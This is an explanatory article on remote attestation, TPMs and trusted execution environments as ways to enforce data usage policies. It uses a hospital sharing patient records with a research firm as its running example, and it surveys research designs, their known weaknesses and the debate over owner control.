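# Remote attestation and trusted execution as enforcement for usage policies

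## What attestation proves and what a usage policy needs

Remote attestation is a protocol in which a computer's hardware signs a statement of what software the machine has loaded, so that a remote party can check it. Network operators can use it to keep compromised laptops off a network, and cloud customers use it to check a rented server before sending it secrets. In a more demanding use studied in computer security, a sender releases data only to a machine that has proved it runs software that will enforce the sender's usage policy. A usage policy is a set of rules on what the recipient may do with the data after receiving it, such as what they may use it for, how many times, and until when.

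Suppose a hospital agrees to send patient records to a research firm. The firm may use the records for one named study, may read each record at most three times, and must delete everything after 30 days. Encryption in transit protects the records from eavesdroppers on the network, but it can't enforce any of these terms, because the firm's server has to decrypt the records to analyse them. They are then ordinary files on a machine that the firm administers. An employee can copy them to a second disk, open one a fourth time or use them in an unrelated project, and the hospital won't see it happen. A contract makes these acts breaches, which gives the firm a reason to comply, since it has money and a reputation to lose. But the hospital can enforce the contract only after someone discovers a breach.

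The hospital wants a program on the firm's side that controls the staff's access to the records, checks every use against the terms, and refuses the fourth read. Such a program is a policy monitor, known in the security literature as a "reference monitor". A simple one is not especially hard to write, but the firm owns the computer it runs on. An administrator there can replace the monitor with a copy that allows three thousand reads, or leave it in place and read the records directly from memory. Attestation can expose the replacement, but blocking the memory read requires hardware isolation.

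### The TPM: a record of what the machine loaded

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component with its own memory and keys, separate from the computer it reports on. It can be a chip on the motherboard or code that the main processor runs in a protected mode. *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification from the industry consortium Trusted Computing Group (TCG), allows both. ISO and IEC approved the design as an international standard in 2015, and TCG has kept revising it. TCG's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a March 2025 revision among the previous versions.

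The TPM's main function is to support measured boot. When a computer powers on, the processor first runs a fixed piece of firmware. Before handing control to the next program, the firmware computes a cryptographic hash of that program, a short number that in practice no other program will share. It sends this hash, called a measurement, to the TPM. The next program does the same for its successor, so the firmware measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, and so on.

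The measurements go into platform configuration registers (PCRs), of which a TPM has 24 according to Intel's *TPM Event Logs*. Software cannot simply write a value of its choice into the registers that hold the boot record. It can only extend them:

$$\text{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\text{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here *m* is the new measurement, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and *H* is the hash function. If a register starts at P₀ and the machine loads firmware, bootloader and kernel with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, the register ends at H(H(H(P₀ ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃). If the firm installs a doctored kernel, the bootloader hashes it before it runs, so the register already holds the wrong value when the doctored code starts. To hide the change, the code would need a further input that returns the register to the expected value, and the hash function makes such an input infeasible to find. Arthur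 and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, give this as the reason for using a one-way hash, since it means software can add measurements but never remove them.

A doctored bootloader could record a false measurement of the kernel, but the firmware would already have recorded the doctored bootloader. Each component measures the next, so nothing measures the first code to run. TCG calls such a component a root of trust and defines it as one that must behave correctly because nobody could detect it misbehaving. The hospital has to rely on the manufacturer's certificate for assurance that it does.

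The TPM reports its registers by signing them with an attestation key that never leaves it in readable form. The signed statement is evidence, called a "quote" in TPM vocabulary. Software may also ask the TPM to sign other messages, so an attacker could submit a fake quote for signature. To prevent this, TCG's specification requires every genuine quote to begin with a fixed four-byte marker, and the TPM refuses to use an attestation key to sign any outside message that begins the same way. Since a register holds only a single number, the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. A remote party checks the log by replaying it through the extend formula, because a falsified log gives the wrong final value.

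None of this stops the firm from booting whatever it likes. TCG explicitly allows a platform to enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. Enforcement comes from making something valuable depend on the report. One way is sealing, in which the TPM encrypts a secret and decrypts it only while the registers hold approved values. The UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* says the secret can be bound either to literal register values or to any values signed with a specified key. Binding to literal values breaks whenever someone updates the measured software. Binding to signed values survives updates, but whoever holds the signing key decides which software qualifies, so for a usage policy the key holder should be the hospital or someone it trusts.

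Intel describes a virtual TPM as a TPM in software, typically inside the hypervisor (the layer that runs virtual machines). If the firm controls the hypervisor, it also controls the virtual TPM, so quotes from that TPM give the hospital little assurance unless a lower layer attests the hypervisor.

### The TEE: a place the owner cannot look into

A TPM records all the software on a computer, which is a lot of code for a hospital to vet, and it doesn't hide the hospital's records from an administrator once the machine is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces these problems by providing a region of the processor that the machine's own operating system is meant to be unable to read or alter. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) surveys the main commercial kinds. Intel's SGX, on sale since 2015, protects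 part of a program, called an enclave. The processor reserves memory for enclaves, blocks the operating system and the hypervisor from accessing it, and encrypts the traffic between itself and the memory chips. AMD's SEV protects an entire virtual machine instead, and products of this kind are called confidential VMs.

SGX and AMD's SEV both take a measurement at launch. SGX hashes the enclave's code as it loads. On AMD machines, a secure co-processor hashes the initial contents of the virtual machine into a "launch digest", and the newest version, SEV-SNP, also covers the layout of the memory pages (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022, *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*). So the hospital only has to approve one monitor or one virtual machine image, and can ignore whatever else the firm has installed. The hardware is still part of the trusted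 computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

Enclaves lose the contents of their memory when they stop, so they need sealed storage. The processor derives an encryption key from a secret inside the chip and the enclave's measurement. The enclave encrypts its data under that key and stores the result on the firm's disk. The processor would derive a different key for a modified enclave, which therefore couldn't decrypt the data.

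### The exchange

In January 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, published the standard vocabulary for attestation in *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. Their architecture, RATS, has three main roles: the attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result. In the hospital case, the firm's machine is the attester and the hospital's record server is the relying party. The verifier may be a program on that same server or a service the hospital hires. The verifier relies on two further roles. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider publishes the measurements of approved software. In one of the RFC's examples, a healthcare system might refuse to send health records to a machine unless it knows the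 machine is in a good state.

With a TEE on the firm's side the exchange runs as follows.

1. The firm starts the policy monitor inside the TEE and asks for the records. The verifier replies with a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
2. The monitor generates a fresh key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private half there. It hands the nonce and the public half to the attesting part of the hardware.
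3. The hardware puts both together with the monitor's measurement and signs the bundle with the attestation key. On SGX a special Intel enclave does the signing, after it has checked that the monitor's report really comes from the same processor.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with its reference values.
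5. If everything matches, the record server encrypts a data key to the public key in the evidence and sends it over. The records can travel at any time, since without the data key they are unreadable.
6. The monitor recovers the data key, decrypts records as the policy allows, and seals the key if it has to survive a restart.

The nonce stops the firm from replaying evidence it collected before it tampered with the machine. The public key ties the release of the data key to the approved code. Without that tie, the firm could get the genuine monitor approved and then use a different program to receive the data key.

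TCG (2025), the consortium's newer attestation framework, classifies the steps up to the verifier's comparison as explicit attestation. It classifies sealing as implicit attestation, in which a machine can use some capability only in an approved state, so successful use serves as proof of that state. A usage policy generally needs both an explicit check before the first release and a sealed key for every session after that.

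The verifier may itself be vulnerable, because it has to parse bytes that the firm writes. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) observe in *TrustMee* that current verifiers use a native-code plugin for each hardware platform. These plugins are often linked to large C libraries with a history of serious bugs, and a flaw in one plugin can compromise the verifier for every platform. Their remedy is to run the platform-specific code in a sandbox.

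### Four claims that are easy to run together

Attestation directly supports the claim that the firm's machine loaded the approved monitor. After this exchange, the hospital may also believe that the monitor is still running unaltered, that it enforces the policy correctly, and that the records cannot leave by another path. These three claims need additional arguments, which get weaker from the first claim to the last.

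Even the claim that particular software was loaded holds only if the hardware measures that software accurately and nobody has extracted the attestation key. Anyone who has the key can sign evidence for any software.

The measurement dates from launch, so it cannot show whether the monitor is still running unaltered. A machine with SEV-SNP can produce new evidence at any time, whereas earlier versions of SEV could do so only at launch, but the new evidence repeats the old launch digest. A fresh nonce does not solve this. Birkholz and colleagues point out that it shows when the hardware signed the claims, which may be long after it collected them, and that the machine's state can change immediately after the signature. The hospital has to infer that the monitor is still unaltered because the TEE keeps outsiders from changing the code. That inference is reasonable unless the monitor has an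 exploitable bug, in which case a malformed input file could take over the monitor without changing its measurement.

One partial remedy is a Linux feature, which Intel lists as IMA, that measures files at runtime and extends those measurements into a PCR as well. Another, control-flow attestation, goes further. An instrumented program emits a trace of its jumps as it runs, and the verifier replays the trace against a graph of the jumps the program should be able to make. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues adapted one such scheme, ReCFA, to their verifier, and they report that standard verifier frameworks do not support it directly.

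A hash identifies the monitor but doesn't show whether it enforces the policy correctly. TCG's specification makes the same point with a bank and a thief, both of whom behave predictably. A reviewer has to read the monitor's source code, confirm that it compiles to the measured binary, and publish the reference value. The hospital's confidence can be no better founded than that reviewer's work. It helps if the evidence also covers the monitor's configuration in readable form. The TrustMee system does this for one container platform by reporting the permitted programs and commands instead of a hash of the policy file. The hospital can then see which rules are in force, but it still relies on the reviewer to determine whether the code applies them properly.

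The hospital's own terms show how much is left to the monitor's design:

- **Three reads** need a counter that survives restarts. If the monitor seals the counter to disk, the firm can save a copy of the file at zero and put it back after the third read. Sealing keeps the file secret and detects edits to it, but an old file is still a valid file. The monitor needs a counter in hardware that only goes up, such as the ones TPMs contain.
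- **Thirty days** need a clock, and Birkholz and colleagues note that in many TEEs the only clock is outside the TEE, where the TEE cannot trust it. The firm can set that clock back.
- **One study** needs some test of purpose, and software cannot observe purpose. The monitor can accept only the study's approved analysis programs, which is a fair proxy. It has no say over what the firm does with the results.

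A crude way to replace the counter and the clock is to have the monitor request permission from the hospital's server before each read, with a new nonce every time. The server stops answering after the third request for a record or on day 31. The firm then needs no trustworthy clock or counter, but the hospital's server must be online for every read. To delete the data, the monitor erases the data key. This makes the copies on the firm's disks useless, provided the monitor does erase the key and has never passed it on.

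Attestation gives the least support to the remaining claim, that the data cannot leave by another path. Isolation stops an administrator from reading memory, and a reviewer can check which outputs the measured code is designed to produce. But the firm is entitled to some output, because the study depends on it. A researcher who is permitted to view a record can photograph the screen. If the monitor releases only statistics, enough of them may reveal individual patients. Data can also leak through side channels, such as the timing of the monitor's memory accesses, which the launch measurement does not describe.

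### Who the adversary is

Most commercial work on TEEs addresses a different threat. A company rents a server and distrusts the host, meaning the cloud provider's staff, its hypervisor, or an intruder who has taken over either. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki and colleagues use a typical adversary model. They assume that the provider may control the host operating system, the hypervisor and the network, but that nobody can make the TEE produce valid evidence for false claims. The customer wrote the code, checks the evidence and receives the results, and the host is not supposed to see anything.

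In usage control, the sender fears the recipient, who may own the machine, choose its software and have unlimited physical access to it. The recipient also gets legitimate results from the monitor, so it cannot be shut out the way a cloud host can. Ménétrey and colleagues mention both situations in their survey, citing viewers who tamper with video software to get around copy protection and virtual machines exposed to untrusted cloud hosts. The same hardware serves both situations, but not equally well. When Intel brought SGX to large servers in 2021, they report, it raised the protected memory from 128 MB to 512 GB but dropped the integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks. That change may be acceptable to a cloud customer whose provider guards its buildings, but it is worse for a hospital whose adversary can open the machine.

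The IETF architecture does allow for a hostile owner. In one of its use cases, a manufacturer ships a machine-learning model inside its devices and wants to hide the model from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". Birkholz and colleagues say that in many cases the device's owner must not be able to modify the attesting environment or extract its keys. They add that physical possession makes some attacks possible, so a verifier may choose to trust only particular devices, such as those on its own premises. The hospital could require this, but the firm's researchers would then be working on the hospital's computers.

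## Attesting the recipient's whole computer with a TPM

Researchers began to design attested usage control about a decade before enclaves went on sale. They relied on the TPM, which was available in ordinary PCs and reports on everything the machine has loaded. Their designs therefore require the sender to judge the recipient's whole software stack, from the firmware to the document viewer.

### Checking a laptop before it connects

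*Attestation-based Policy Enforcement for Remote Access* (Sailer, Jaeger and colleagues, 2004) considers an employee who connects to the company network from a laptop at home. The employee largely administers the laptop, so the company doesn't know what runs on it. An intruder on the laptop could use the employee's connection to get past the company firewall, and confidential files downloaded to the laptop could leak. Sailer and colleagues built a system at IBM in which the company's VPN server, which handles remote connections, checks the laptop's software before letting it onto the network.

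The laptop measures its BIOS, bootloader and kernel. The kernel then uses IMA, the Linux measurement feature, to hash every program, shared library and kernel module before loading it. A laptop running a desktop environment and a web browser produces a log of 400 to 550 entries. The VPN server looks up each entry in a database of about 25,000 known hashes, which covers only one Linux distribution, Red Hat 9.0. Someone has to sort the software behind those hashes into classes: malicious, vulnerable over the network, vulnerable only through local files, able to change the kernel without leaving a measurement, or acceptable. A single malicious program makes the laptop distrusted, and the laptop gets the top rating only if all its software is acceptable.

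If the laptop has a good rating, the server delegates enforcement to it. A firewall in the laptop's kernel drops all traffic except to and from the company network, and the server can confirm the firewall is there from the kernel's hash. For the most confidential data, the company accepts only a kernel that cannot write to a local disk. The laptop then holds the data only in memory, and after it disconnects, the firewall blocks all network traffic until a reboot has cleared the data.

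The employee may start new software after the first check, so the server keeps asking for a fresh signature over the TPM's register and for any new log entries. Sailer and colleagues call this an "integrity heartbeat". In their prototype, the first full check took about three seconds and each later signature about a fifth of a second. If the new entries show that the laptop no longer qualifies, the server disconnects it. This stops further downloads, but the company still depends on the firewall and the diskless kernel to protect files already on the laptop.

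This falls short of what the hospital wants. The policy controls where data can travel, but it doesn't limit how often the employee reads a file or for what purpose. The threat model mainly covers intruders and malware, and it explicitly excludes anyone who watches the screen.

### Keeping the key away from the recipient

Sandhu and Zhang (2005), in *Peer-to-Peer Access Control Architecture Using Trusted Computing Technology*, applied control to each use of the data instead of to the connection. In one of their motivating cases, which resembles the hospital example, a physician sends a patient's records to a consultant, who may read them for a limited time but not pass them on.

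In the protocol, Alice has a document that Bob wants to open on his office PC. Bob's machine sends Alice a signed measurement of the application that will display the document, then a signed measurement of its policy monitor and the monitor's public key. If Alice accepts both measurements, she encrypts a document key and a policy with that public key and sends them to the monitor, which seals them so that only the same monitor on the same machine can recover them. The policy might allow Bob ten views, and the monitor enforces it without further decisions from Alice. Each time Bob opens the document, the monitor requests a current measurement from the application and compares it with the values in the policy. If they match, it decrypts the document, passes it to the application encrypted with a temporary key, and reduces the number of remaining views by one.

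If malware has altered the application, its measurement no longer matches and the monitor refuses access. Withdrawing approval from software that has not changed is harder, for instance after someone finds a bug in it. Alice can push a new policy to Bob's machine, or the monitor can check for updates periodically. Sandhu and Zhang concede that both methods involve delay, since the two machines may not be online at the same time, and that immediate revocation may need an online service that the monitor consults at every access. The same service would help if Alice allows Bob ten views in total across a desktop and a laptop, because otherwise the policy has to move with him between the machines to keep the count right.

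In their design, Sandhu and Zhang assume that nobody attacks the hardware. They also assume that the processor and a secure kernel keep applications out of each other's memory, which a TPM alone does not do.

*A Technical Architecture for Enforcing Usage Control Requirements in Service-Oriented Architectures* (Agreiter, Alam and colleagues, 2007) discusses when a sender needs technical enforcement. A contractor with an outsourcing deal worth hundreds of thousands of euros already has good reason to follow the client's rules. But a web service that negotiates health insurance may have a strong interest in keeping the customer's data, so the customer may want technical enforcement.

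Their architecture takes two measurements, or hashes, at startup: one of everything from the BIOS to the operating system, and one of the Java virtual machine and the framework that keeps Java programs in separate compartments. The data owner compares both with known good values and decides whether to release the record. The framework then checks programs by signature instead of by hash, and runs only those that a trusted provider has signed. One of these programs, the enforcing agent, holds the policy and approves or refuses each action in the document viewer, such as printing. If a physician may read a record for 48 hours, the framework runs the agent at regular intervals, and when the time is up the agent stops the viewer and makes the record inaccessible.

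So the agent responds to the passage of time, but the protocol doesn't repeat the two startup measurements during use. It also gives an approved viewer full access to the decrypted record, on the assumption that the viewer won't misuse it. Agreiter and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They had not yet implemented the architecture, and they left open whether controlling whole applications is fine-grained enough or whether the operating system should check individual calls. Neisse, Pretschner and Di Giacomo (2013) later built a framework that works at more than one level, including the operating system and the message bus that connects a company's services, and used trusted computing to detect tampering with the enforcement software.

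The most direct treatment of changes during use is *Security Enforcement Model for Distributed Usage Control* (Zhang, Seifert and Sandhu, 2008). Its prototype is built on SELinux, a Linux extension that makes the kernel check a mandatory policy on every access, even for programs with administrator rights. The data provider verifies the client machine's boot chain and enforcement components, then releases a medical record with a usage policy, which the client translates into SELinux rules. These rules let the medical application read the record only while an integrity switch and a location switch are both on.

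A background service periodically reads the measurement log and turns off the integrity switch if a protected file has a second entry, which means its contents have changed. Another service watches the machine's network address or Wi-Fi access point and turns off the location switch if the machine moves. Because SELinux checks permission at every read and write, the application can lose access to a file it already has open. The integrity check slows access only slightly, from 88 to 95 microseconds.

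However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SELinux cannot revoke access to a file that the application has already mapped into its memory. No later check can take back data that the application has read. The location test is also weak against a hostile recipient, who may run the network that supplies the address.

### Too many acceptable hashes

All these designs compare measurements with a list that somebody has to maintain. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, pointed out that users may install any subset of a program's patches in any order. Twenty independent patches have 2²⁰ subsets, which gives about a million possible versions even if order is ignored. Few of those will exist in practice, but the sender can't know in advance which.

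A per-file log like the one in the IBM system avoids part of the problem, because two patches to different files add two entries to the database rather than four combinations. Sealing data to literal register values has no similar remedy, because any update breaks the seal. Sadeghi and Stüble note in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that restoring a backup to a machine with a different configuration can also lock a user out of sealed data, even if that machine is just as secure.

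Sandhu and Zhang's sample policy includes the hash of the viewing application, so a sender who had issued a thousand such policies would have to revise all of them after one update to the viewer. Gopalan, Gowadia and colleagues (2012) proposed decoupling the authorisation logic from remote attestation, which should make such updates easier to handle, though someone still has to examine the new version.

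The delay also weakens security. Haldar and colleagues expect the sender's list to lag behind current software and recipients to postpone patches so that their software stays on the list. In the hospital case, the research firm would keep running a server with a published vulnerability because the hospital had not yet approved the fix.

### The gap between measurement and use

As with the policy monitor earlier, if a malformed file takes over the firm's document viewer at 9:20, the takeover does not appear in the evidence that the hospital requests at 9:21. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a system checks something and relies on it later, when it may have changed.

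Sailer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they cannot detect a compromise that happens after a program loads. They propose looking up each program's known vulnerabilities and deciding whether to treat it as already compromised. This is sensible, but it doesn't address bugs that only the attacker knows about. A heartbeat doesn't help either, because it detects newly loaded programs, and the attacker hasn't loaded one.

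The gap is wider for usage control because the recipient may be the attacker. Sadeghi and Stüble mention an attack that doesn't need a malformed file. Operating systems move parts of memory to the hard disk when RAM runs short, and anyone who can edit the disk, including the firm's administrator, can change that memory before the system reads it back.

The log also cannot show that a program is still running. Sailer and colleagues note that their policy agent could have started, been logged and then exited. They rely instead on the kernel, which must be running if the machine is running, and whose firewall blocks almost everything by default. This works for a rule about network traffic, but it would not work for a rule that needs a separate program to keep running and count reads.

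### From a hash to a behaviour

The remaining difficulty, which Haldar and colleagues regard as the most serious, is that somebody has to vouch for the behaviour of the program behind each hash. This takes a lot of judgement, because the hash doesn't show what the program does. The IBM system, for example, gives one kernel a medium rating because it supports a modem, and modem traffic can bypass the firewall. A program's behaviour also depends on its input. Sailer and colleagues mention that Microsoft Word can run macros, so the same unmodified binary may do whatever the writer of a document tells it to.

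Haldar and colleagues propose a remedy called semantic remote attestation, which puts a trusted virtual machine between the hardware and the application. This virtual machine is a language runtime like Java's, not the kind that cloud providers rent out. The sender attests the runtime by hash, then asks it to check or enforce specific properties of the program inside. For example, the hospital could require that the analysis program do all its input and output through an interface that cannot open arbitrary network connections. The hospital could also send its own test code for the runtime to execute, within limits that the firm's machine sets.

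A patched or rewritten program now passes as long as it has the required properties. Since the runtime can monitor the program as it executes, it can also report on inputs and on state during use, which narrows the time gap. But the sender has to trust whoever wrote the runtime, as well as the underlying operating system and hardware. The sender must also ask for the right properties, because a program can pass every test and still leak data in a way nobody thought to test for. The method works only for portable code such as Java bytecode. Haldar and colleagues consider native machine code too low-level to analyze this way.

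In property-based attestation, a third party judges the computer's configuration. In the version that Sadeghi and Stüble published in 2004, a trusted body examines a configuration and certifies that it has some property, such as strict separation between processes or built-in measures that conform to privacy law. Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, described the mechanisms as translating the properties that a sender demands into concrete configurations and vice versa. The hospital can ask whether the firm's server has the property without having to learn which operating system it runs. Stanford CIS (2005) reported a follow-up by the same two researchers and three others that applied the idea to sealing. Data sealed to a property can still be unsealed after a patch, provided the patched system still has that property.

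The hospital now has to trust the certifier. Sadeghi and Stüble want to hide the configuration from the sender so that senders can't favour particular products, but this also prevents the hospital from double-checking a doubtful certificate. They do ask that misbehaviour by the certifier be detectable. A harder problem is that the certifier may not be able to do its job at all. Sadeghi and Stüble call determining the properties of a real configuration "difficult, if not impossible", and they leave the evaluation method outside the scope of their paper. Agreiter and colleagues object to the dependence on a third party and propose that an agent on the client run the tests, but then the hospital must once again decide what to test.

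Earlier IBM work by Sailer and colleagues measured which code a machine loads but not how information flows between programs. PRIMA, which Jaeger, Sailer and Shankar proposed in 2006, adds the machine's mandatory access-control policy to the evidence. If the policy prevents a game or a web browser from sending data to the policy monitor, the verifier can leave both out of its assessment. Agreiter and colleagues describe this mainly as a gain in efficiency, because fewer things need measuring, but it also gives the sender a reason to believe that untrusted software cannot corrupt the monitor. The sender relies on the kernel to enforce the policy, on whoever analysed the policy for forbidden flows, and on any program that must accept untrusted input to filter it safely. PRIMA still does not establish what the monitor does with the data.

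### Who chooses the recipient's software

If these difficulties were solved, a sender could require a particular operating system and viewer, and the recipient could not substitute others. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, objected to this kind of control in his FAQ on trusted computing. He argued that the technology would move control of a PC from its owner to software and media companies, which could use it to lock customers in.

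The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took a similar view but proposed a change to the design. In a 2003 white paper, excerpted in Boing Boing's *EFF's Trusted Computing white-paper* (2003), EFF staff technologist Seth Schoen called remote attestation the most significant of the four feature groups in Microsoft's plans. Schoen accepted that attestation is useful for detecting unauthorised changes to software, but objected that it detects changes equally well when the owner has authorised them. His "owner override" would let an owner physically at the computer make it sign any statement, true or false. Malware could not do this remotely, so owners could still use attestation to detect tampering on their own machines.

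The IBM remote-access system would still mostly work with the override if the company owns its employees' laptops, because the company would then control the override. In the hospital case, the override would defeat usage control, because the research firm owns the server and could report the approved monitor while running something else. No compromise is possible, because the hospital needs evidence that the machine's owner cannot falsify, and the EFF proposed the override to let the owner falsify it.

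Defenders of attestation reply that it doesn't force anyone to do anything. A TPM doesn't stop the owner from running any software, and a recipient who dislikes the sender's terms can decline the data. The hospital has no duty to send patient records to a machine it can't check. Sadeghi and Stüble consider most complaints about trusted computing speculative. They also cite the related defence that the operating system fully controls the TPM's functions, so users benefit as long as their operating system is trustworthy.

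The strength of the reply depends on what the recipient would lose by declining. The research firm can negotiate, look for data elsewhere or set aside one server for this study and run what it likes on the others. A consumer has far fewer options. Sadeghi and Stüble observe that many banks already supplied software for only one operating system and that many websites supported only one browser. People could still use alternatives, but attestation would make that impossible. A vendor could also seal documents to its own word processor so that OpenOffice cannot open them, and a user who declined the terms would then lose access to files they wrote themselves.

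Attestation can concentrate the market without anyone intending it. A sender who cannot examine every configuration will approve a few popular ones, and Linux users may be excluded just because nobody checked their systems. Property-based attestation was partly a response to this, though a small software project would still have to persuade a certifier to evaluate its software. Measuring the whole computer also causes some of the intrusion. A sender who could verify the policy monitor alone would have much less reason to care which operating system the recipient uses.

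## Putting the policy monitor inside an enclave

With an enclave, the sender does not have to judge the recipient's whole computer. Within a few years of SGX going on sale, researchers were moving usage-control monitors into enclaves. Their designs differ mainly in how much of the recipient's own work must also be done inside the enclave.

### Why one design keeps the TPM

*Distributed Usage Control Enforcement Through Trusted Platform Modules and SGX Enclaves* (Wagner, Birnstill and Beyerer, 2018) proposes a policy monitor that combines a TPM with SGX enclaves. The paper assumes a recipient who uses the computer legitimately, has physical access to it and can influence its state, and it describes the existing TPM protocols as impractical for this case.

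A TPM alone leaves the research firm's administrator two fairly easy ways to get the hospital's records. The administrator can attach an ordinary debugger to the approved monitor while it runs and read the decrypted records from its memory. This doesn't change the TPM's registers unless the machine also measures programs at runtime. The administrator can also start a separate process on the same machine and have it request the records. Because the TPM's evidence describes the whole machine and not the requesting process, the hospital receives a correct quote and encrypts the data to a key that the administrator's process chose.

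SGX blocks both routes, because the processor keeps the debugger out of the enclave and the evidence covers a specific enclave and a key generated inside it. But the enclave can't monitor what ordinary programs do with a file, so it can only control data that stays inside enclaves. The firm would have to rebuild its statistics package to run inside an enclave, without many of the operating system services it normally uses. Wagner and colleagues therefore use SGX for only some usage control requirements and add the TPM to protect a more powerful enforcement component on the recipient's machine.

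One version of this combination is for data exchange between companies. A connector enclave communicates with the sender, and a decision enclave evaluates the policy. A kernel module enforces the policy from outside both enclaves, where it can intercept the system calls of ordinary programs.

1. The firm's machine boots and records measurements of the operating system, the kernel module and the ordinary analysis programs in the TPM.
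2. The connector enclave checks the decision enclave by local attestation, in which one enclave proves its measurement to another on the same processor.
3. The connector enclave requests a quote from the TPM and compares the register values with a list from a third party that the hospital trusts.
4. The connector enclave and the hospital carry out remote attestation, which gives them a shared key.
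5. The hospital sends the records and the policy, encrypted under that key.
6. The connector enclave gives the policy to the decision enclave and releases records to ordinary programs only where the policy allows it. The kernel module then intercepts each use, and the decision enclave permits or refuses it.

The hospital attests only the connector enclave. It has approved that enclave's code, which stops if the TPM quote is wrong, so the hospital can also infer from a successful attestation that the kernel module was correct at boot. But the administrator can again use a debugger to read any record released to an ordinary program, so the policy has to specify which data may leave the enclaves. For example, the hospital might keep names and diagnoses inside and release age bands to the statistics package.

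Enclaves also slow programs down. *Trusted Enforcement of Application-specific Security Policies* (2021) notes that crossing an enclave's boundary typically adds much more overhead than crossing a conventional one, and a monitor that checks every use may cross it often. Birrell, Gjerdrum and colleagues (2018) compared three places to put an SGX-based monitor. Putting it at the data source required no changes to existing applications, but increased latency by 35 to 62 percent for simple ones. Building it into the application added only 0 to 14 percent, but under a weaker threat model. Against malicious recipients, having the application delegate the checks to a separate monitor performed best. The hospital has to assume that the firm may cheat, so it can't count on the lowest figures.

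### Attestation across several machines

The firm may spread its work over several computers with different hardware. In his doctoral thesis at Karlsruhe, *Trustworthy Distributed Usage Control Enforcement in Heterogeneous Trusted Computing Environments*, Wagner (2024) divides the policy monitor into components that can run on separate machines. An enforcement point intercepts each use of the data, and a decision point evaluates the policy. Other components store facts such as the number of reads so far, or carry out duties such as writing a log entry.

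If the hospital had to attest all of these components itself, it would need to know how the firm had arranged its systems, and it still wouldn't know whether the components communicated securely. In Wagner's design, the hospital attests only the application that receives the records. That application attests its enforcement point, which attests the decision point, and so on down the chain. Each attestation also sets up an encrypted channel. If an attestation fails, the enforcement point refuses the use.

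The firm could defeat this by supplying its own list of acceptable measurements for the later checks. To prevent that, the hospital sends the identity of its own measurement store along with the records, and every component in the chain must use that store. The hospital also sends the policy with the records over the same channel. Otherwise the firm could have the hospital install the policy at a genuine decision point that the receiving application never consults.

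Wagner also found that existing TPM protocols were unsafe against a dishonest recipient. A TPM quote has a field that the requester fills in. Several protocols, including IDSCP, link a quote to an encrypted connection by filling this field with a hash of the verifier's nonce and a key or certificate belonging to the connection. Companies in the International Data Space, a data-sharing scheme, use IDSCP to attest each other's systems.

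The firm could put its own computer between the enforcement point and the decision point. The enforcement point sends a nonce and expects a quote over a particular hash. The firm computes that hash and submits it, as if it were a nonce, to another program on the decision point's machine that answers attestation requests. That machine's TPM signs a genuine quote over the hash, and the firm passes the quote back. The enforcement point then accepts the firm's computer as its decision point, and the firm can answer "allow" to every request.

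Wagner's remedy is a protocol called MSCP, which performs the key exchange inside the TPM. He also extended an existing key-exchange protocol, EKEP, so that machines with different hardware (TPMs, SGX or ARM TrustZone) can attest each other. TrustZone divides a device into a normal and a secure "world" and has no remote attestation of its own, though a TPM implemented in firmware can provide it. Wagner built a boot process that measures the software in both worlds.

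He applied formal verification to IDSCP, MSCP and EKEP and tested the full framework in a smart-manufacturing scenario. He argues informally for the security of the overall design, assuming that the components have no bugs, that applications disclose data only when the policy permits it, and that the hardware protects the data against every attacker and prevents anyone from restoring old states. Real hardware meets these conditions to varying degrees, so he also developed a score that data owners can use to judge how well a given system can enforce their policy.

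### Generated enclaves and public ledgers

*Securing Remote Policy Enforcement by a Multi-Enclave based Attestation Architecture* (zum Felde, Morbitzer and Schütte, 2021) addresses a different problem, which is that a sender with many policies and analyses would have many enclave measurements to approve. In its MECT architecture, a service on the recipient's side generates enclaves from fixed code templates and policy parameters. As Wagner describes it, the sender approves the templates and remotely attests a central management enclave. That enclave then attests the generated enclaves locally, and they receive data only if their measurements match what the sender approved.

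The hospital could, for example, approve a template that computes survival rates for a chosen treatment and age group. The firm could then fill in the treatment and ages without a new review. The generated enclave contains little besides this calculation, so there is less code to trust than in a general-purpose monitor. But the hospital must examine the permitted parameters as carefully as the code. If the firm can narrow the age group to a single day of birth, it may get one patient's outcome from a template meant for statistics. Zum Felde and colleagues built a proof of concept and compared it with other architectures on trusted code, flexibility, performance and modularity. The main benefit they report is simpler and more secure attestation.

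*Blockchain based Resource Governance for Decentralized Web Environments* (Basile, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2023) presents ReGov, a framework for individuals who share files directly with each other. In its example, a diver named Bob shares a photograph of a rare whale with Alice, a marine biologist. Alice may open it only in research applications, only in Europe, at most 100 times and for up to 20 days. Her computer sends a request with SGX evidence, and Bob's server checks the evidence and her identity before sending the photograph and the policy. An enclave on her computer stores both, evaluates the rules and keeps a usage log.

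A blockchain stores an index of shared files and a copy of each policy, which only the file's owner can change. Bob can also use it to request the usage logs from everyone who holds his photograph. The logs can help him discover misuse but not prevent it, and Alice's machine can ignore the request. In the procedure Basile and colleagues describe, the blockchain program returns the logs after collecting all the responses, so one recipient who doesn't respond may hold up the whole check.

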